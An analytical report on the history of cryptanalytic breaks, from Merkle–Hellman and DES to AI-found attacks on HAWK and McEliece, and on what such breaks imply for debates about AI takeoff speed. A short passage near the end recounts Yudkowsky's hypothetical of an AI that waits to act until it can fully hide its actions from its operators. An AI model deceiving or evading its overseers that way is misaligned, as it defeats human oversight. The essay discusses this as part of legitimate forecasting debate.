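| Attack | Key ingredient | Year of ingredient | Year of target | Year of attack | Lag (years) |
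|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir on Merkle–Hellman | geometry of numbers | 1896 | 1978 | 1982 | 4 |
| Low-density attack on knapsacks | LLL | 1982 | 1978 | 1983 | 1 |
| Shor on RSA | Simon's quantum algorithm | 1994 | 1977 | 1994 | under 1 |
| Small-characteristic discrete logarithms | factorization of X^q − X | 1830 | 2001 (pairing schemes) | 2013 | 12 |
| Castryck and Decru on SIKE | Kani's theorem | 1997 | 2011 | 2022 | 11 |
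| Anthropic on HAWK | the symmetry that replaces ζ with −ζ | 19th century | 2022 | 2026 | 4 |
| Holdout distinguisher for McEliece | Hermite interpolation and Hasse derivatives | 1878 and 1936 | 1978 | 2026 | 48 |

The median ingredient was 86 years old when the attack appeared, but the median lag is only four years because, for most of the time these results had been available, the schemes they helped break did not exist. The table omits the collision attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 because their main ingredient was a set of techniques that Wang developed herself.

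The lags also depend on which ingredient we count as the main one. Shamir's attack relied on an integer programming algorithm that Hendrik Lenstra had built on Minkowski's geometry of numbers and circulated in 1981. If we count from Lenstra's algorithm, the lag is one year instead of four. The HAWK attack needed a method for turning a hidden symmetry into a key, which van Gent and Pulles published in 2025. Counting from that method also reduces the lag to about a year.

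The McEliece lag of 48 years is even less certain. The distinguisher counts how often a polynomial's zeros repeat, which normally means looking at its derivatives. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the second derivative of x² is 2, which equals 0, so ordinary derivatives give the wrong count. Helmut Hasse's version of the second derivative gives 1 instead. Hasse's derivatives had existed for decades when McEliece proposed his scheme, but Hemmert and Wiemers first used higher derivatives in a distinguisher for the scheme in September 2025, less than a year before the holdout method.

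SIKE is the clearest case of available mathematics going unused. Everything needed for the basic test had been published before SIDH existed. Castryck's slides, *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman*, credit the formulas for gluing two curves together to a paper from 2000 and describe the formulas for the later steps as classical.

The table probably understates how long mathematics can be available before it is used in an attack. A result that nobody has used yet has no attack date, so the longest lags may be missing.

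### Why tools stay unused

Few people know both the mathematical tool and its cryptographic target. Kani's theorem comes from pure geometry. Decru and, later, Ghoshal and colleagues each found their targets by accident while trying to build something. Even then, the link wasn't obvious. Decru told Nature that he and Castryck had sketched the mathematics on a whiteboard, but he wasn't sure it would work until they ran it on a PC.

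This explanation doesn't fit HAWK, because its designers, as Saarinen points out, knew most of the attack's ingredients, and two of them had helped develop some. A better explanation seems to be researchers' habit of using only one symmetry of the number system, complex conjugation. In 2002 Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo published an attack on a different signature scheme and suggested extending it, but only for that symmetry. As far as Straznickas and Weis know, later work on HAWK's type of problem also used only complex conjugation, although the symmetry they needed is just as elementary.

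Another possible reason is that schemes attract little attention until they are close to becoming standards. When HAWK advanced in May 2026, NIST said that a main challenge would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions". Daniel Apon replied in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) that this sounded like work for the international research community, not for NIST. In practice, no particular person or group in that community is responsible for doing it.

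Still, researchers had not neglected HAWK. Mureau and Pellet-Mary cite 14 works since 2023 on HAWK or the lattice isomorphism problem behind it. SIKE was broken 25 days after NIST moved it to the fourth round, but the idea behind the attack was already two years old, so the announcement probably did little to prompt it. Neglect better explains the case of McEliece, whose security argument gave researchers little reason to work on distinguishers.

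Researchers also seldom publish failures, so others can't tell whether a tool failed or nobody tried it. According to Anthropic, the first AI agent to examine the key idea for the HAWK attack rejected it too early. If a person working alone had done that, the idea would probably have disappeared without a record.

Overly pessimistic published assessments can have the same effect. In its May 2026 status report, quoted by Straznickas and Weis, NIST wrote that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number systems. Van Gent and Pulles wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security, but that the new avenue of attack might be theoretically interesting. Pulles presented the work at a NIST conference in September 2025. About nine months later, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that supplied the missing symmetry.

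Some researchers publish their failures, which helps others who want to improve on their attacks know what to avoid. Nelson and colleagues explained that their polynomial-time claim failed because they had left fractional ideals out of their count. Straznickas and Weis reported that they could not extend their attack to symmetries that must be applied more than twice to return to the starting point.

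### The hindsight objection

Every proof uses older results, so anyone who looks back from a discovery will find some. A cryptanalyst who knows 1,000 mathematical tools can combine them in about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, almost all of them useless. On this view, the discovery is choosing the right combination, and we learn very little from the age of the tools in it.

The HAWK attack gives this objection some support, because its parts could not be combined without changes. Ducas's proof that his algorithm keeps making progress fails on the lattice that the attack constructs, so Straznickas and Weis had to adapt a different argument from a 2024 paper by Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen. They also needed the lattice, which nobody had written down before.

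Robert's attack on SIDH is an even better example. It uses Lagrange's four-square theorem, which dates from 1770. By the table's rule, the theorem had been available for 11 years, because SIDH appeared in 2011. But Robert published his attack only 11 days after Castryck and Decru published theirs. Before theirs, nobody knew that SIDH could be broken by building a map of a particular degree, so there was no reason to use Lagrange's theorem.

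A stricter definition of unused mathematics would therefore require that somebody had already asked the question that the tool is used to answer. HAWK meets this standard, because van Gent and Pulles had in effect posed the question in 2025, and the symmetry used to answer it was already well known. SIKE meets it less clearly, because although Petit had shown in 2017 that the published points could be dangerous, apparently nobody had asked when a walk through a network of surfaces ends at a product of two curves. The 11-year lag for SIKE includes the time it took to find the right question, while the unused part of the HAWK attack went unused for only about a year.

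### Rival discoveries

If the tools are ready and only attention is missing, several groups should find an attack at about the same time once people start looking, but most attacks should have a single discoverer and no close rivals if choosing the right tool takes a rare insight.

Most of the attacks in the table had rivals. Joux and an independent team both found the new discrete-logarithm method, Maino and Martindale were close behind Castryck and Decru, and Brickell's low-density attack came at about the same time as Lagarias and Odlyzko's.

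Three attacks on HAWK appeared within about two months. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted theirs only two days after Anthropic's announcement, but their paper contains full proofs and describes a working program, so they had probably done most of the work beforehand. They can't yet say whether the three attacks are different enough to combine.

This is evidence against the view that each break depended on one person's unique insight. But it doesn't show that there is a large stock of unused mathematics, because a new result can also lead several groups to an attack at about the same time. The low-density attacks came about a year after LLL. Mureau and Pellet-Mary started from a 2025 result about quaternions, and Anthropic's attack used the 2025 method of van Gent and Pulles. In these cases, researchers used new tools soon after they appeared, which would leave few unused.

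A stock of undiscovered attacks is more plausible when rival groups find similar attacks long after the necessary mathematics became available. Only the SIKE and discrete logarithm cases fit that description, and the SIKE groups had been in contact with each other. The HAWK attacks may also have a common cause in AI, since Anthropic's and Luo's both came from AI models.

### A burst followed by a slowdown

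If much of the published mathematics is still unused, a searcher who knows the whole literature could use it up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that published results make 100 undiscovered attacks possible and that new mathematics adds five more each year. Researchers who find 5% of the available attacks each year would publish five a year, and the stock would stay at 100. A new searcher who finds half of the stock each year would publish 50 attacks in the first year, then 28, 16, 11 and 8. The rate would eventually return to five a year, because new mathematics would again limit it.

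This calculation ignores the new mathematics that each attack adds. Castryck's talk of 18 October 2022 lists five improvements to the SIKE attack, less than three months after the original paper. If every two attacks made one more possible on average, the rate in the example would settle at ten a year instead of five. If each attack made at least one more possible, there would be no slowdown. AI models are also improving, and a better model might find combinations of four or five tools where an earlier one could combine only two. That would produce a series of bursts of attacks, or one long burst.

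Some evidence from 2026 looks like the start of a burst. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* counts three independent efforts between 17 and 28 July, which produced attacks on HAWK, reduced AES and McEliece challenges. Anthropic says Mythos found the HAWK attack after an extensive review of the literature, which is how someone would search for unused mathematics.

If earlier researchers have already applied most of the relevant mathematics to famous targets, we should expect the largest gains elsewhere, and the results also roughly fit this pattern. Mythos improved the attack on a reduced version of LEA by about 40 bits, but its gains on the far more studied AES were small. It also improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, each by less than tenfold, or about 3 bits. Poseidon fits less well, because its gain was small even though it dates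 only from 2019. Anthropic predicts that many less-studied ciphers have weaknesses "lying dormant" and has begun to audit other schemes, though it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

CryptanalysisBench provides the strongest evidence against a large stock of easily found breaks that need only existing mathematics. The models it tested found design flaws in only two of 142 schemes at full strength, though runs longer than two hours might find more. The main advances on McEliece also don't fit an AI-driven burst. The holdout distinguisher owed little to AI and continued a line of earlier papers, which looks more like rapid development of new mathematics than a late use of old mathematics.

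It's too early to look for a slowdown, but two measurements would help detect one. The first is the age of the newest mathematical result used in each attack. If the stock of unused older results is running out, attacks should increasingly depend on results from the previous year or two. The second is how many new flaws successive AI models find in a fixed list of schemes with the same budget. A falling number would suggest that the stock is nearly exhausted. If better models keep breaking the same schemes with decades-old mathematics, the main limit has been the searcher's skill, and a slowdown could be a long way off.

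## Why cryptanalytic progress can look more sudden than it is

Steady progress can look like a jump if people notice an attack only once somebody can run it. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2^120 operations, and cryptanalysts gradually reduce this to 2^70. At a billion operations a second, the running time falls from about 40 billion billion years to 37,000 years, and users can keep using the scheme. A further reduction by a factor of 2^20 brings the time down to 13 days and makes headlines, although the earlier reduction, by a factor of 2^50, was the larger advance. SHA-1's first collision, for example, came twelve years after the largest single improvement in the attack.

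Measuring attacks in bits removes this threshold effect, but it doesn't tell us whether the cases we remember are typical.

### Thin margins and forgotten gains

Designers keep security margins small to make schemes faster, so a modest advance can look like a break. If an attack improves by 5 bits, a scheme with a 4-bit margin falls below its security target and people may call it broken, though hardly anyone would notice the same improvement against a scheme with a 50-bit margin.

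Rainbow, a signature scheme in NIST's first post-quantum contest, fell slightly short of its security target before it was broken. Rainbow Team's *Modified Parameters of Rainbow in Response to a Refined Analysis* (2020) reports that two NIST researchers had lowered the estimated work for the smallest version to 2^139 gates, 4 bits below the requirement. The designers had chosen the parameters to meet that requirement "almost exactly", so they enlarged them slightly. Three months later, Rainbow Team's *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020) accepted that Beullens's new attacks were sound but argued that Rainbow still met NIST's levels if the estimate included memory access. In 2022 Beullens recovered keys for the original smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. On one core at three billion cycles a second, that is 2^49 cycles, or 2^63 gates at 2^14 gates per cycle.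 The work had fallen by about 76 bits in under two years, a reduction equivalent to 114 years of cheaper hardware. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* says that new parameters could have repaired the scheme, but NIST didn't standardise it.

Kyber-512, the smallest version of the scheme that became ML-KEM, also has a thin margin. Bernstein cites its designers' estimate that an attack takes 2^151 gates, which is 8 bits above NIST's minimum but could be wrong by as much as 16 bits in either direction. He also describes a simple improvement that removes almost 10 bits from such estimates. That is more than the 8-bit margin, but the estimates are so uncertain that he doesn't count Kyber as broken. Few people outside cryptography have heard of this improvement, though news of SHA-1's 11-bit loss in 2005 spread far beyond the field.

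Lattice attacks improved every year from 2018 to 2023, mostly by small amounts. People thinking about cryptanalytic progress are more likely to remember the break of SIKE than those six years. We therefore can't use a list of famous breaks to estimate how often attacks improve suddenly. For that we need a group of schemes that someone chose before knowing which would fail.

### Thirty-three failures out of 69

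The 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017 are such a group. Cryptanalysts had broken 33 of them by November 2023. Bernstein's list puts 21 of these breaks in the first round, one more than the count he gives elsewhere in the paper. The table groups them by the best attack he found in the literature.

| Best attack | Broken in the first round | Broken later |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated in practice | 14 | 6 |
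| Estimated at 2^35 to 2^64 operations | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated at 2^70 to 2^97 operations | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated at 2^121 operations | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 12 |

Most of these failures were severe. Attackers could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second, and one attack on SRTPI decrypted messages faster than their intended recipient could. In 27 of the 33 cases, the attack left security at least 50 bits below the 128-bit target. But EMBLEM missed the target by only 7 bits, on a rough estimate, and the demonstrated attack on Giophantus only distinguished encrypted messages from one another, which the designers had promised nobody could do.

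The count has probably grown since 2023. Bernstein listed KINDI as unbroken, but an AI model found a flaw in its design in 2026. If the flaw affects KINDI's smallest version, the total is at least 34. The recent attacks on Classic McEliece might add another, but under Bernstein's rules a scheme counts as unbroken while the resources an attack requires are in dispute.

Only seven attacks account for the 12 later failures, so the breaks were not all separate discoveries. One attack, by Magali Bardet and colleagues, broke four schemes that used the same type of error-correcting code. According to the Rainbow Team, cryptographers had relied on a 2008 paper that claimed to prove which method was best for the underlying problem. A 2019 paper showed that the proof was wrong, and the new attacks used ideas from that paper. The mistaken proof probably held back progress for a decade, which made the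 correction look more abrupt.

### New schemes and few attackers

About 30% of the 69 post-quantum submissions failed in roughly the first year. A quarter of the remaining 48 failed over the next five years, or about 6% a year. The pattern also appears outside post-quantum cryptography. Bernstein had earlier used the 15 entries in the AES contest to estimate that a new cipher has about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within 12 months.

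These early breaks mostly show that the designers' first estimates were wrong. Many of the schemes had received no outside scrutiny before, so there was no earlier rate of progress to compare the drop with.

The weakest schemes fail first, which leaves a stronger group, and attackers may lose interest in schemes that nobody expects to use. The lower failure rate after the first year therefore doesn't mean that a scheme becomes safer as it gets older.

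Bernstein's data give some support to the idea that attention matters. NIST selected 28 of the 48 surviving schemes for its second round, and 10 of those later failed, compared with 2 of the 20 it dropped. He suggests that the selected schemes may have attracted more attackers, or that NIST preferred fast schemes and fast schemes are less secure. But if we treat each group of schemes that failed to the same attack as a single scheme, the comparison becomes 6 of 24 against 1 of 19. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven, so the difference may be due to chance.

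### Differential cryptanalysis

Secrecy is harder to correct for. *Differential cryptanalysis*, the approach behind Wang's hash collisions, became public between 1988 and 1990. An attacker asks for the encryptions of two messages that differ in chosen bits and predicts how the difference will change from round to round. Ciphers such as DES, the Data Encryption Standard, mix in the key by flipping bits of the data. The same key flips the same bits in both computations, so mixing in the key doesn't change the difference, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

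DES also passes the data through lookup tables called *S-boxes*, which make the prediction uncertain. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 8 of the 32 possible input pairs with a certain difference produce the same output difference, so the attacker's prediction is right a quarter of the time. A pattern that spans more rounds depends on more S-boxes, and the chance that all the predictions are right falls roughly exponentially with the number of rounds.

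In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an 8-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. They could break versions with up to 15 of DES's 16 rounds in fewer than 2^56 operations, the number needed to try every key. They later extended the attack to the full cipher by finding ways to skip some of the first and last rounds. The extended attack requires the key's owner to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages, which total more than a million gigabytes.

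To the public, differential cryptanalysis was a new and powerful method. But Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, then revealed that his team had known about it in 1974. IBM called it the "T attack" and designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. Many people suspected that the secrecy concealed a trap door in the cipher.

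Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but outsiders had already worked out several of the criteria by studying the published S-boxes, so we don't have to rely only on his word.

IBM and the NSA therefore saw no jump in 1990. The public was catching up with knowledge that was already at least 14 years old in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a cipher called FEAL. Secret knowledge also made the public jump smaller, because the designers of DES knew about the method. The Japanese company NTT presumably didn't when it designed FEAL, and den Boer broke the four-round version. DES lost at most 9 bits, going from 2^56 operations to 2^47 messages, and Coppersmith points out that getting someone else to encrypt a message is much harder than running a computation on your own machine.

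Secrecy can also hide a real jump. Between 1974 and 1988, IBM's researchers knew of one of the most powerful attacks on ciphers, but it didn't appear in the published literature. Coppersmith doesn't say whether they found it in a week or developed it over years, so we can't tell if the original discovery was sudden. The Flame malware's chosen-prefix attack was also secret until somebody found it in use.

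A public history of attacks may therefore contain too many jumps or too few. If an intelligence agency found a fast algorithm for lattice problems tomorrow and told no one, the published estimates would keep declining slowly. We know about the T attack only because one of the people involved wrote about it twenty years later.

### AES and RSA

AES has been a standard for 25 years without a practical attack on the full cipher. The table shows how the amount of work needed to attack its 128-bit version has changed. The figures for 1998 and 2000 come from *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems* (2010), and the 2013 figure is calculated from the speedup Anthropic reported in 2026.

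| Rounds attacked (of 10) | Year | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1998 | 2^40 |
| 5 | 2000 | 2^31 |
| 6 | 1998 | 2^72 |
| 6 | 2000 | 2^44 |
| 7 | 2000 | 2^120 |
| 7 | 2013 | about 2^98 |
| 7 | 2026 | 2^89 |
| 10 | 2011 | 2^126.1 |

Attacks on AES improved fastest when the cipher was new. The attack on six rounds improved by 28 bits in two years, before AES became a standard. The attack on seven rounds has improved by 31 bits in 26 years, or 1.2 bits a year, and still needs an impossible number of chosen messages. The 2011 attack on the full cipher saves less than 2 bits compared with trying every key and, according to *Using quantum key distribution for cryptographic purposes*, is no more practical.

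Cryptography Engineering adds that AES has withstood substantial non-public testing by the NSA. Outsiders can't inspect that testing, but the US government allows AES with longer keys for top-secret communications. It would be unlikely to do so if it knew of an attack it expected other countries to find.

Using AES as an example also introduces a selection effect. AES won a contest in which about a third of the entries failed within a year, and people cite it because it has lasted. Its record is evidence that a cipher can resist attack for decades, but not that a typical new cipher will.

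RSA has lasted even longer, since 1977, and factoring records have grown fairly steadily. Here, progress looks less smooth when measured by the work an attack requires. The number field sieve lowered the estimated work of factoring a 2,048-bit number by about 29 bits, slightly more than the drop for MD5 in 2004. Nobody saw a jump, because factoring a number that size remained far from feasible. The method also took several years to develop.

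RSA's age may make it look better tested than it is. Green writes in Cryptography Engineering that too few people have worked on any of the main public-key problems, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

### Which jumps remain

We can correct for thresholds by tracking the estimated work needed to break one fixed version of each scheme. The table does this for the main cases. The ranges reflect different ways of counting operations.

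| Scheme | Fall in bits | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 65–100 | one paper |
| Rainbow, smallest version | about 76 | under two years |
| Pairings with a 4,892-bit field | 57–69 | about 14 months |
| HAWK-512 | 42–69 | one paper |
| Classic McEliece, smallest version | 61, if the estimate holds | three months |
| MD5 | 27 | one announcement |
| Merkle–Hellman, 100 weights | 12–19 | about two years |
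| SHA-1 | 19 | eight years |
| AES, 7 rounds | 31 | 26 years |

The SIKE break remains a jump after every correction we can make. No ordinary security margin would have absorbed a loss of 65 bits, and the underlying design was 11 years old. The discrete logarithm break also remains a jump. The benchmark algorithm for those fields was almost 30 years old, so we can't explain the break by saying the problem was new, although few people had been working on it for much of that time.

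HAWK's security also fell by a large amount, but a break was less surprising because the scheme was only four years old and relied on a problem that was new to cryptography. MD5's 27-bit drop came in a single announcement, but Wang had been developing her techniques since at least 1997. If she had published each improvement as she found it, outsiders might have seen several smaller steps.

Progress against SHA-1 and seven-round AES appears more gradual, though for SHA-1 it includes an 11-bit step in 2005. Progress against McEliece looked gradual to specialists who followed the work on distinguishers, but sudden to everyone else. Merkle–Hellman's small fall in bits understates the damage, because the attack also changed how fast the work of breaking the scheme grows with key size.

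NIST's submissions give a rough idea of how common large falls in security are. Among the 48 schemes that survived the first round, six attacks took at least 50 bits off the 128-bit target of one or more schemes in just under five years. That is slightly more than one a year, or one for about every 40 scheme-years of public scrutiny. The rate may be too high for our purposes, because the falls are measured from the designers' target and not from the best earlier attack. One of the six, which broke both BIG QUAKE and Round2, was also so simple that it looks more like the correction of an oversight than a mathematical advance.

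## Whether such breaks are evidence about AI progress

Forecasters who expect smooth progress in AI and those who expect sudden leaps disagree about the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could last years or days. A single paper cut SIKE's security by at least 65 bits. This seems to favour a fast takeoff, but neither side has based its case on cryptanalytic breaks. Their relevance depends on how much attacking one scheme resembles building a generally capable machine.

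### Christiano and Yudkowsky

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of this debate from economist Robin Hanson with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, replied to the essay line by line, and the two then argued about it in a published chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

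Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasons that before anyone can train an extremely powerful AI, somebody else can train a slightly worse one, which would already be very valuable. If one system could improve itself from human level to far beyond it in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the takeoff would have started then. He expects jumps mainly where few people have invested, because well-funded projects have already made the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo beat the trend in Go programs because a large laboratory entered a field led by individual programmers, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress.

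Yudkowsky denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had both nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He infers that a small change in design can add a very wide range of abilities at once, since evolution turned an ape into a human with fairly few genetic changes. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can.

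Yudkowsky also argues from feedback, comparing an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research but expects this to happen in stages. After AI first doubles the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

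Cryptanalytic breaks are not evidence for or against this feedback. The attack on SIKE gave researchers new tools, but it didn't improve itself or make the researchers smarter.

The breaks are more relevant to another part of the exchange, where Yudkowsky described an AI system that doesn't work until somebody adds one missing technique. Christiano answered that this happens all the time in individual projects but not at the state of the art, where big wins are hard to find. One idea produced an enormous win at the state of the art against SIKE, but that field was small, whereas Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021. Attacks on AES and RSA, the most heavily studied targets, have improved more gradually. MD5 fits this pattern less well, because it was widely used when it lost 27 bits of security. Still, the record is roughly what we would expect if Christiano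 were right, though he doesn't make this argument himself.

### Surveys of other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives a rough idea of how often technologies jump. It reports on AI Impacts' search through 37 trends, or 38 by the count on the organization's main page. Ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987. Another five events each put a measure between ten and a hundred years ahead.

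About 32% of the trends contained at least one century-sized jump. But the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats this figure as a rough upper bound for technology in general. Such jumps made up only 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a data point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a neural network famous for its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was very short.

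Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in measures of a single product feature, compared with 0.7 for everything else, though many of these jumps were small or uncertain. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The number of operations needed to break one scheme is a similarly narrow measure, so we should expect it to jump more often than an attacker's overall abilities.

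Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the record-holding ship. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly far enough to make the crossing, so the jump didn't require a sudden advance in aircraft.

None of AI Impacts' completed case studies deals with cryptography. The forecaster Nuño Sempere included it in a survey of 50 technologies, which he took from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing only dramatic cases. He thought 19 had a discontinuity and another 13 might have one. He called 12 of the 50 cases (24%) big. He rated cryptography a plausible discontinuity of medium size because of the *one-time pad*, which encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Nobody can break it if the key stays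 secret and is never reused. The one-time pad was an advance in making codes, so Sempere didn't use cryptanalytic breaks as evidence either.

Sempere's 24% covers a technology's entire history, but the dispute over takeoff is about one stage of AI's development. He also guessed that about one technology in ten would have a jump that meets AI Impacts' strictest standard, and that those that do would have around a 1% chance of one each year. These figures imply about a 1% chance per decade for a technology we know nothing else about. For AI he raised the two figures to 30% and 2%, which implies 5 or 6% per decade, though he said he hadn't made this adjustment in a principled way.

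### Large gains on existing hardware

Unlike these surveys, the cryptanalytic cases prove that software alone can reduce the computation a task needs by a factor of 2^60 or more, as it did against SIKE. If AI developers found an improvement that large, they could use it immediately in their existing data centres.

Some AI forecasts rule out such a break by assumption. A takeoff model from Open Philanthropy treats better software as a multiplier on computing power. In its illustration, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of about 3.3 bits in five years. At that rate, a gain of 65 bits would take 98 years. The model assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods rather than by discovering a new algorithmic paradigm, so its results can't be used to estimate how likely such a discovery is.

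In an online discussion, one reader of Christiano's essay similarly suggested that AI researchers might be solving some crucial subproblem with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than necessary, for example exponentially when a polynomial method exists. A strong precedent would be an algorithm that both slowed this growth and solved problems of the usual size at least 100 times faster. Another participant knew of no example with significant economic impact, but said that even one would make them more sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff.

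The attack on SIKE easily meets the reader's two conditions, but it had little economic impact because NIST never standardised the scheme. Shor's algorithm has had a large impact, since it has led governments and companies to start replacing their public-key cryptography, but its speed-up depends on hardware that nobody has built. The cryptanalytic cases are therefore good precedents for a sudden advance in mathematics, but not for a sudden change in the economy.

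### Hidden shortcuts and partial success

Public-key schemes are designed to make decryption quick for the key's owner and infeasible for everyone else. A fast method therefore certainly exists, and an attacker only has to find the secret it uses or some way around it. When a scheme breaks completely, the size of the jump mostly reflects the enormous gap its designers created between decrypting with and without the key, and tasks such as translation and medical diagnosis have no such built-in gap.

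This objection doesn't apply to every break. MD5 has no secret key that makes collisions easy to find, and no secret lets anyone compute discrete logarithms quickly in a small-characteristic field. Attacks still greatly weakened the security of both. Nature may also contain shortcuts that nobody designed. The human brain shows that an efficient route to general intelligence exists, but it doesn't show how many more ideas AI developers need to find one.

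A better learning algorithm can also save only a limited amount of computation. Suppose training an AI system takes 2^86 operations and uses 2^43 words of text. An algorithm that reads every word once needs at least 2^43 operations, so it can save at most 43 bits. To save 65 bits, an algorithm would also have to learn from far less text.

A partly successful attack on a scheme is also much less useful than a full break. Christophe Petit's 2017 attack on unbalanced versions of SIDH came close to the eventual break, but it didn't make SIKE any easier to attack. By contrast, a translation program that gets 90% of sentences right is already useful, and its developers can sell it while they improve it. This makes gradual progress easier to see and fund in translation than in cryptanalysis.

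But Yudkowsky and Christiano also discuss abilities for which partial success may be worth very little. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what those actions mean, and good reason to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour.

### Averages and bottlenecks

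General capability covers many tasks, so a jump in one of them may barely affect it. Suppose an index averages the computation needed for 100 tasks, measured in bits. If a new algorithm removes 100 bits from one task and leaves the others unchanged, the index falls by one bit. On the hardware scale, that is 150 years of progress for the task and 18 months for the index.

The effect on a whole project can also be small because the other steps still take time. Suppose one step takes a share f of the total time, and a new algorithm reduces that step's time to zero. The project still takes 1 − f of the original time, so it becomes 1/(1 − f) times faster.

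| Share of the work that becomes free | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Beyond a certain point, the size of a jump in one step hardly affects the speed of the whole project. If a step that takes 90% of the work becomes 2^10 times faster, the project speeds up 9.9 times, and making that step 2^65 times faster instead would raise the project's speedup only to 10 times.

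Checking was the bottleneck in Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES, taking about four times as long as finding the attack. Even if the model had found the attack instantly, the whole process would have been only about 1.25 times faster.

Bottlenecks can also make progress sudden. Suppose a project has five equally long steps, and AI cuts the time they take to zero, one step after another. The project runs at 1.25 times its original speed after the first step is automated, then at 1.67, 2.5 and 5 times, and after the last it takes no time at all. Christiano doesn't expect a jump at that point, because he thinks that when AI replaces people, they will still be improving the output modestly rather than slowing the work. He thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people spend a long time unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly start.

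Yudkowsky's argument also relies on bottlenecks. He says it does little good to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, because regulators take far longer to approve it. He therefore expects early AI to have little effect on world output until some system becomes powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

### One algorithm behind many tasks

The averaging example assumes that each task has its own algorithm. If a single algorithm underlies all 100 tasks, one discovery could improve them all. A tenfold saving on every task would move the index by 3.3 bits, more than a 100-bit jump in three of them would. So for general capability, the number of tasks an idea improves can matter more than how much it improves any one of them.

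Impagliazzo's five worlds raise the same question for cryptography. Modern cryptography is impossible in three of them, which differ in how common hard problems are. In Algorithmica, computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In Heuristica, some cases are hard, but they are rare. In Pessiland, hard cases are common, but nobody can efficiently produce one together with its solution, which cryptography requires.

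The break of SIKE eliminated one scheme but not the others. A method that worked against every possible public-key encryption scheme would show that we don't live in Cryptomania, the only one of the five worlds where such encryption is possible. A polynomial-time algorithm for subset sum would show that we live in Algorithmica, where ciphers and signatures fail too. No actual break has come close to either result. Shor's algorithm breaks the widest range of schemes so far, but it doesn't break those based on lattices or error-correcting codes.

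Algorithmica would also make a form of learning easy. A computer can quickly check whether a given network of logic gates fits a set of examples, so in Algorithmica it could also quickly find the smallest network that fits. But a fast method that could learn every small network from examples would also learn to imitate AES with an unknown key, which would break AES. If ciphers like AES are secure, no learning algorithm can be both fast and completely general.

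This doesn't rule out a common core for the tasks people care about, which rarely look like ciphers. Today's leading AI systems use much the same kind of neural network and training to learn writing, programming and mathematics. A better training method can improve many of these abilities together, so learning algorithms are more like a common core than any single problem in cryptography is. These algorithms also attract enormous funding and attention, so by Christiano's reasoning, everyone is unlikely to have missed a huge gain in them.

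### Cryptanalytic skill and general capability in 2025–2026

AI systems have recently made fast progress in cryptanalysis. Anthropic says that within one year, language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Anthropic sells these models, but results on CryptanalysisBench also suggest fast progress. Among schemes with known practical breaks, Claude Mythos 5 solved more than four times as many as the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

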